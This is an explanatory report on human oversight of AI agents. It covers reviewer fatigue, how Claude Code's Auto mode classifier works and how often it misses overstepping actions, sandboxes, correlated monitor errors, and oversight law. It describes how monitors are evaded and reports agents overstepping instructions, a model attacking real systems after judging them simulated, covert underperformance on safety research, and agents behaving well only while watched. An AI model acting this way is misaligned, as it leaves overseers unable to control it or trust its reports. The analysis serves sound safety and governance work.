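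The second result applies to that shared score, provided the players can avoid every unsafe action. Among the safe combinations of strategies, at least one has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost by changing strategy alone without making the outcome unsafe.

In one experiment, an AI model played an agent and another played a human. They trained on 114 scenarios with simulated tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On average, the agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human learned to oversee 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. These rates are close to ideal, but the model playing the human never tired, and the scenarios guaranteed safety whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw. Someone also had to label which steps were risky so that training could be scored.

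The guarantee weakens if the agent's goals differ from the human's. Suppose each player's score at each step can differ from the shared score by up to *κ*. Overman and Bayati show that when acting alone benefits the agent, it can lower the human's total score by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before it. If *γ* is 0.99, the limit is 400*κ*, so a small difference at each step can add up to a large loss over a long task.

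The human in the game also can't intervene unless the agent asks. In Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding they were simulated, and an agent that makes this mistake has no reason to ask. Letting an agent choose when to ask can save reviewers time on ordinary uncertainty, but a company still needs approval rules that apply whether or not the agent recognizes the danger.

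### Measuring reviewers and limiting their workload

A company can measure some of the numbers these calculations need. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves in an hour, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent.

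If the workload goes over the limit, the system should slow down the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise the reviewers are likely to keep up by reading less. The limit should depend on attention as well as time. One person spending 15 seconds on each request could approve 240 an hour, but a reviewer with Turan's capacity of 25 requests would begin to tire after about six minutes.

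To keep the workload within the limit, Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that affect the outside world, or that the system is unsure about. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep using their skills.

The company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, called canaries, and measuring the share that reviewers reject. It can also reuse past cases, first giving people enough time to work out the correct answer and then checking whether reviewers reach it under a normal workload. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how many errors reviewers miss because of the workload.

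Estimating the catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. At the web shop, review costs more than it saves if reviewers catch fewer than 8.3% of errors. If they caught about 14% of 100 planted errors, the true rate could still be below 8.3%, and ruling that out with 95% confidence would take about 200 planted errors. Planting that many could also make reviewers more alert than they are when errors are as rare as usual, so the estimate may be too high.

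Day-to-day approval records can provide an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time or as the work gets more complex. A decline could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Planted errors can help tell the two apart.

### When nobody knows the odds or the loss

The break-even rule is least reliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose an action could cause a $1 billion loss, and experts' estimates of the probability range from one in a billion to one in a million. The expected loss is between $1 and $1,000. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a review is worth between $0.14 and $136. The low figure doesn't justify 15 seconds of an engineer's time, while the high figure would justify more than an hour.

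Experience can't narrow this range quickly. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a million, a company would need to observe about three million independent actions under the same conditions without a catastrophe. It would need about three billion to be equally confident that the probability is below one in a billion. A new model or tool can change the conditions long before then, and the actions aren't independent if agents copy one another's mistakes.

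Records from other companies are of limited help because companies do not disclose every failure. A risk assessor may not even know which catastrophes to consider because, as Reid and colleagues note, nobody can list a general-purpose agent's possible actions in advance.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. The $1 billion figure would have to include harm to people outside the company, and possibly deaths, which have no agreed price. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that an agent's actions can hurt people who had no part in the decision to use it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore review too little, even if its arithmetic is correct.

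Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, expanding its role as evidence of good work builds up. This could work for common errors, which would show up within a few hundred tasks, but a clean record over that many tasks is almost no evidence about the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster. Limiting what the agent can access is easier to justify, because it reduces the possible loss whatever the probability of disaster.

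## Can automated checks take over part of the oversight?

Software can make some of the decisions that tired reviewers make badly. It can also limit the damage an agent does, without judging the agent's actions. The best-documented example of automated judgment is Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a second AI model replaces most approval prompts. By mid-November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in Auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions launched by other programs still began in Manual mode.

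### How Auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules settle most actions. The agent may read and search files without a check, and it may edit files in the project folder because the user can review and reverse those edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and handing work to a subagent, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or refuses them.

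The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons more carefully about the blocked actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. But this second step also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

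The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, turning off logging or changing a live system. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorized the action, and a vague request is not supposed to count. At the web shop, the agent could run the tests, but the classifier should block it from putting the new version online unless the engineer had clearly asked for that. Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. To send company secrets to an outside service, for example, the engineer would have to leave Auto mode or run the command personally.

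The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Removing the results keeps out most prompt injections, which a separate filter looks for. But the classifier then can't check facts that appear only in those results. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

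After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it can't ask anyone, the process ends instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check would mistakenly refuse only about four of every 1,000 harmless actions, so an agent that reaches the limit in ordinary work has probably been trying things it shouldn't.

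The limit counts refusals, so it doesn't stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed, but if it keeps trying dangerous actions, each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss one. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three dangerous attempts, it would allow at least one 43% of the time.

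### Sandboxes, permissions and backups

Other safeguards reduce harm without judging individual actions. Each leaves people with different work.

| Safeguard | What it does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Refuses actions that look dangerous or unauthorized | Say which services to trust, take over after repeated refusals, review the finished work |
| Sandbox | Limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach | Decide what goes inside, test the isolation, check whatever leaves |
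| Narrow permissions | Withhold tools, commands and keys | Work out what the task needs, remove access afterwards |
| Backups | Restore an earlier state | Notice the damage, choose what to restore, deal with effects the backup doesn't cover |

Staufer and colleagues record that Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that restricts access to both files and the network. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, because people don't need to approve commands that can't reach anything important. But sandboxes take a lot of upkeep. Each new tool needs configuring, and allowing network access for a task weakens the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent could still delete the web shop's order records if someone had put the only copy there. The break-ins during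 the 2026 security tests show that people can also be wrong about whether the isolation works.

Narrow permissions can back up an automated check. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright, and that Gusto limits what its agents can reach before Auto mode checks an action. But permission rules can't express many of the limits people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, and human labelers confirmed only about a third of those matches. A rule can block a particular file or command, but it can't enforce an instruction never to publish secrets, because that depends on what a file contains.

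The ability to undo an agent's changes helps only if someone uses it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that showed an agent what each command had changed and let the agent undo it. In 102 tasks with a hidden danger, only three of the 66 in which the agent undid changes ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. In another set of tasks, which included leaks of passwords and keys, the system did no better than having no safeguard, because undoing a command cannot make a leaked secret private again.

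### Evidence from Anthropic and its contractors

The main evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

However, Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of Auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 Auto mode sessions, reversing the result.

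The manual group would also have included more dangerous work if users followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and those accounts may not be typical.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about each project, such as whether its code was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to make the changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

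Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in Auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so Auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. A similar automated reviewer in Codex made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

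### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

Miss rates for Auto mode range from about 6% to 81%, depending on what the test counts as dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: data leaks | 1,000 artificial attempts | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, after the changes | Artificial attacks | 7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: experiment with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
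| Anthropic: real cases | 52 actions that overstepped instructions | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate sample |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions | 142 actions beyond an ambiguous request | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues: actions the classifier examined | 91 of those 142 | 70% | 32% |

The 81% comes from an independent stress test that Ji and colleagues, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, published in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as canceling old computing jobs, and varied how clearly each request identified its target. They used a fixed rule to determine which targets the user had authorized, and placed similar targets next to them that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

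Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Ji and colleagues' requests repeatedly make the user's agreement hard to determine. The classifier also can't check who owns a job, because it doesn't receive the agent's tool results.

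The 81% miss rate also includes 51 edits to project files, which Auto mode allows without running the classifier. Leaving them out lowers the rate only to 70%. One kind of task, deleting old stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate was still 64% across the other three kinds.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's or applying it to ordinary use. They tested one model with simulated tools, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Still, the stress test shows that Auto mode added little protection when authorization was unclear. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with Auto mode and 29.7% with no approval.

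### Judging what a command does

A more recent independent test, by Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University, measured how many tasks ended in harm. In 682 programming tasks that each contained a danger, harm occurred in 14.8% with Auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In the 102 tasks where the danger was hidden in the code a command would run, rather than in the command itself, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The latter difference could easily be due to chance, given the small number of tasks. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used another company's model as the agent, so the results are better evidence about Auto mode's design than about the product with its usual models.

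They also built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to reach the network. An AI reviewer compares this record with the user's request. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the agent and reviewing model unchanged, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the tasks with a hidden danger and from 14.8% to 10.0% in the others. In a separate comparison, more information also made the reviewer less likely to block harmless work. It refused 62% of harmless commands when it had only the conversation, and 1% when it also had the record.

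This suggests that the classifier has trouble with hidden dangers mostly because it lacks information, which a person reading the same command would lack too. A typical approval decision took about three seconds, which is too short for most people to read a record of the command's effects for every action. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it has to block network access during the trial run and couldn't test the web shop's apology to every customer by sending it.

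### Would a similar model make the same mistakes?

A checker that resembles the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 actions, and a checker misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one action in 10,000 is both dangerous and allowed. Now suppose half of the agent's dangerous actions come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. If the checker allows all of those and still misses 10% of the rest, it misses 55% overall, and about one action in 1,800 is both dangerous and allowed.

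Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. The measure they built on starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance. If they agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

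"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so choosing a checker from another company may not be enough. This evidence comes from exam-style questions and older models, and may not carry over fully to agents' actions.

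Models can also be too lenient toward their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked 10 models to rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own. In one comparison, a model rating code in a fresh conversation scored a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection.

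Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from continuing the same conversation. Auto mode's separate classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so it should avoid some of this bias, though it can't avoid blind spots that come from similar training.

Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on prepared examples can make a monitor look better than it is, because the bias is strongest when a model judges actions it has just produced. Anthropic's results show a similar pattern, with miss rates of 17% on agents' real mistakes, 11% on planted commands and 5.7% on artificial leaks, though the real cases may have been harder. Monitors that look for deliberately poor work may also have blind spots. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the sessions in which staff noticed its GPT-6 Astra model covertly underperforming on safety research, according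 to a November 2026 report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

People can also make the same mistakes as an automated checker. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both. A sandbox is more independent than either because its restrictions don't depend on how harmless a command looks.

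### Freed attention or lost judgment

Some people conclude that automated checks free human attention for the decisions that matter. Before Auto mode existed, according to Vorwerck, an engineer at Nuro built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. In Turan's model of reviewer fatigue, a person with fewer requests to review stays more reliable, which supports the idea.

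Auto mode normally returns refused actions to the agent rather than giving the user a short list of risky actions to study. Some users still review sensitive work by hand, but others may use the time they save to produce more. Anthropic reports that business customers who use Auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which also need review.

Others conclude that automated checks remove the last independent judgment. The web shop's engineer may know, without the agent or the classifier having been told, that a customer is disputing an old order and the company must keep the record. A single classifier also serves a huge number of users, so one flaw could affect them all, while inattentive people at least make different mistakes from one another. Anthropic itself calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

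Automating checks on routine commands may lose little human judgment, because most people in the experiment approved even clearly dangerous commands. The loss is greater when a request is ambiguous, since often only the user knows what it meant. Ji and colleagues suggest that the system could ask for confirmation instead of refusing high-risk actions the user may have authorized. The engineer might then answer a few questions a day, such as whether "clear out the old orders" was meant to include last month's, which is much easier than judging whether a long shell command is safe.

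## What level of oversight do laws, standards and researchers call adequate?

The break-even rule shows whether a review is worth its cost, but not how much risk a company may impose on other people. Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have proposed different standards for that risk. Some would ban certain agents, some would require a person to decide at particular points, and others would let an agent act as long as someone can step in.

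To see where these standards differ, suppose our web shop has one agent that sorts customer email into folders and another that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the company's bank account. Someone can move a misfiled email to the right folder, but if the payments agent pays a forged invoice, the shop may never recover the money.

### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the strictest position. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance.

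Their scale has five levels, based on what the model controls within a program. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. Below the fifth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such a block.

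Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that several risks grow as people hand over control, partly because errors build on one another and steps that are safe individually can combine into something harmful. They found that more autonomous agents can help with more tasks and need less guidance, but they found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

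Supporters of full autonomy argue that it would come with artificial general intelligence, which could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. Their review supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy better than it supports a complete ban, because it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did useful work with no researcher steering them, although their sandboxes kept them within limits people had set.

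The ban depends on what code an agent can run, not on how much damage it can do. If the payments agent could only read invoices and send money, and couldn't write code, the ban would allow it, even though Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain the account. The ban would cover an email agent that could write and run any script, which makes some sense because a script could forward every customer's messages to a stranger. So the ban doesn't settle how closely the shop should supervise the payments agent.

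### Human decisions at defined points

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives a more practical answer. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities, worked on the report, which followed a meeting in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the tenth of which is human oversight. The reasoning is that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Between those points, people can watch the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help them.

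In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits chosen by the user.

Under this guidance, the web shop's agent could file emails without approval, because filing mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It would need approval to reply to a customer or permanently delete a message. The shop would also want an alert if the agent suddenly began opening the finance director's mail.

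The payments agent is a harder case because almost every payment is difficult to reverse. A literal reading would require a person to approve every invoice, and a clerk who approves dozens a day may stop reading them. The shop could reduce the number of approvals by setting its own limits. For example, it might let the agent pay a known supplier up to $500, and require approval for larger payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. It would accept some small irreversible losses so that the clerk has time to check the payments that could do serious damage.

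OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for using websites, had a similar three-tier system. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. OpenAI's caution about email is sensible, since an agent that only has to sort an inbox can still see any password resets and private records in it.

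The Singapore authority also applied its framework to OpenClaw, the program Yue had connected to her inbox. It recommends putting kill switches in a separate part of the system that the agent can't change. Yue's messages, by contrast, went to the agent itself.

Attackers can also target defined decision points. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that tire reviewers with requests or describe a dangerous action in a harmless-looking summary. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice would be easy to deceive.

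### How much reliability earns how much freedom?

Principle 10 would let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. How long that should take depends heavily on how harmful a mistake would be.

Suppose the payments agent has made 500 payments without an error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If each error loses an average payment of $2,000, the expected loss could be up to $12 per payment. A two-minute check costs $3.33 at $100 an hour and, with a 60% catch rate, would save up to $7.20. The shop would need about 1,080 error-free payments before it could be confident that the check cost more than it saved.

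The same record would be good enough for the email agent, because an error rate of 0.6% would mean about three misfiled messages in every 500, which staff could correct in a few minutes.

The calculation holds only if future payments resemble past ones. If nobody tried to fool the agent with a forged invoice during its first 1,080 payments, its clean record is no evidence that it can recognize one. The shop should restore some checks after a major change, such as a switch to a new model.

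An agent whose goals differ from its users' goals could behave well while people are checking it and cause harm once they relax the checks. The companion report acknowledges that its controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and that it doesn't address misaligned agents working exactly as their developers built them.

### Approving actions or being able to intervene

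Anthropic opposes laws that would require human approval of every action an agent takes. In its February 2026 study of agent use, it concluded that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted by Resilient Cyber. It wants the focus to be on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic made the argument at more length in March, in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It argues that if a person has to approve every step, much of the time saved disappears and the person might as well do the task. It also expects approval fatigue when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It would rely more on people reviewing plans, and on agents asking when they are unsure and flagging actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that reviewing a plan lets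 users judge the overall strategy, which is the part they tend to want to judge.

Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if the law allows them to work with fewer interruptions. Still, the low catch rates in its experiment are good support for its point about attention. The experiment doesn't show that watching works better, because it measured how often people refused a dangerous command and didn't test how often someone watching a running agent would stop it in time.

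In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either one. Nothing malfunctions, and the agent has permission to delete emails. If the emails go to a trash folder, the user can notice the mistake and restore them, so being able to intervene is enough.

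Monitoring isn't enough for the payments agent, because a person who notices a bad transfer a minute later may be too late. Anthropic still regards approval of individual actions as an important backstop, and it points out that a payments agent doesn't need to be able to pay just anyone.

Anthropic's approach and the Singapore framework would probably lead to similar supervision of the payments agent. They differ more in who decides when a person is needed. Under the Singapore framework, the organization decides in advance. Anthropic relies partly on the agent to recognize an important action, though it acknowledges that an action's importance often depends on facts the model can't see. An agent that has mistaken a forged invoice for a real one won't flag it, so a fixed rule about new bank details is safer for payments.

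Anthropic also warns that overly strict rules could lock in today's designs and give an advantage to companies and countries that care less about security. The concern about locking in designs is reasonable because agents are changing quickly. The concern about competitors would apply to almost any safety rule that costs money, so it isn't enough by itself to show that a particular rule is too strict.

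### Certificates that cap autonomy

Customers may be unable to check how often an agent they buy will consult a person. Feng and colleagues propose a digital autonomy certificate that gives the highest of their five autonomy levels at which the agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment.

To get a certificate, a developer would send an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would need renewal, though a small change might qualify for a faster review.

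This could help with the email agent. Suppose it is certified to sort messages, and the shop then gives it a tool for sending replies. The certificate would no longer be valid, so someone would have to consider the new risk. Without a certificate, an agent can gain permissions one at a time until it has far more power than anyone would have approved at the start.

But the email agent and the payments agent could both hold an L4 certificate, which means the user approves consequential actions. The email agent's mistake might waste only a minute, even if the same kind of mistake by the payments agent might cost thousands of dollars. The certificate describes how an agent works with its user, so someone still has to decide which level is acceptable for each job.

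Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks. Such a framework might rate an agent that can earn money entirely by itself as more dangerous than one that needs a user to click "approve" first, but the risks are similar if the user approves without thinking. The shop would also need to know whether a person or another agent gives the approval.

Renewing certificates could also be a serious burden. Developers often release a new model within months of the last one, and each could require new tests. If the issuing body took too long, companies would be tempted to use uncertified agents unless the law required certificates.

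### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law but doesn't apply yet, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the wording given in INNOQ's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively during use. An automated reviewer such as Claude Code's Auto mode could therefore assist the overseer but presumably couldn't replace them.

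The Act sets out what the overseer must be able to do. The left column of this table follows the wording published by activemind.legal and the summary by Mitchell and colleagues. The right column applies the requirements to the web shop.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could involve for an agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Knowing that a long session can erase an instruction, and having access to what subagents did |
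| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a forged invoice may seem routine when the agent recommends paying it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Checking the invoice and bank details as well as the agent's summary |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing a payment before it leaves, or moving an email back |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting a batch of payments with a clear record of which ones have gone out |

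Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt from this rule.

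The requirements to reverse an output and to reach a safe state are especially hard to meet for agents. An irreversible action has to be controlled before the agent takes it. A stopped agent can also leave working credentials behind, as happened at OpenAI, so a good stop procedure would have to revoke the agent's access as well as end its run.

The AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk who knows about automation bias may still approve a forged invoice at the end of a long queue.

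The company that uses a high-risk system has duties too, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU weakened a more general training duty in 2026. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### Which agents the EU rules cover, and when

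Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends mostly on the agent's intended purpose. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is through a list of uses in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can't be high-risk under that list if its intended purpose doesn't match one of the listed uses.

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the web shop's payments agent would probably fall outside Article 14. The email agent would probably be covered if the shop intended it to filter job applications. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and an applicant the agent wrongly rejected might never find out. The Act leaves the shop's own money to other laws and to the shop. Article 14 is therefore a poor guide to how closely a company should supervise an agent that could bankrupt it.

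The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026. They treat connected agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The shop therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read job applications, another score them and a third write the rejections. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't exempt it either, because the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

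The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final classification guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Until it publishes those, companies have little official guidance on what Article 14 means for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

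The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

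Even then, a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years if its developer made only small changes. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and human control of weapons is a separate debate.

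### What US state laws require

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to disclose how they manage risk or to let outsiders check it. None of these laws requires a person to approve an agent's actions.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes developers' main duties under California's and New York's AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

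Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The web shop isn't a frontier developer, so these laws wouldn't affect how it supervises either of its agents. They mainly address much larger harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, but an agent that emptied the shop's bank account would fall far short of the threshold.

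This approach has the flexibility that Anthropic wants, because each developer can change its methods as agents change. Incident reports could also help fill gaps in the public record of failures. But a published framework can be weak, so an audit may confirm that a company follows it without showing that the company has enough people watching its agents, or that those people could stop an agent in time.

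### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The evidence suggested that people couldn't provide the oversight the policies required. Green concludes that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable, because people assume that a human will catch the errors, and that they help agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

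For example, suppose the shop's clerk has to approve every payment the payments agent makes and catches 13.6% of forged invoices, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. About 86 of every 100 forged invoices would be paid with the clerk's approval. The manager could cite the clerk's review as a reason to buy the agent, then blame the clerk for the losses. The agent's supplier could cite the same approvals to blame the shop.

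Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

In their 2026 paper on agents, Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the criticism. Citing Green, they argue that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. But instead of giving up on the overseer's job, they want to make it more manageable with better interfaces, breaks and training. Their point about the limits of testing before release also applies to Green's review before adoption, which can't replace supervision during use. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, although overseeing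 an agent is harder than the work of the officials Green studied, who often had a single score or recommendation to check.

Another reply is that the EU doesn't rely on the overseer alone. The AI Act has separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, so a company can't lawfully sell a badly flawed high-risk system just because a person will watch it. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which should rule out a clerk who approves everything, though that will depend on what regulators accept as proof. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone is assigned to check it.

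Green's objection is strongest when nobody has measured how well the oversight works. The shop could measure this by planting forged invoices among the real ones. If the clerk missed most of them, the shop could block payments to unfamiliar accounts until someone had phoned the supplier. That would protect its money better than requiring another signature and be fairer to the clerk.

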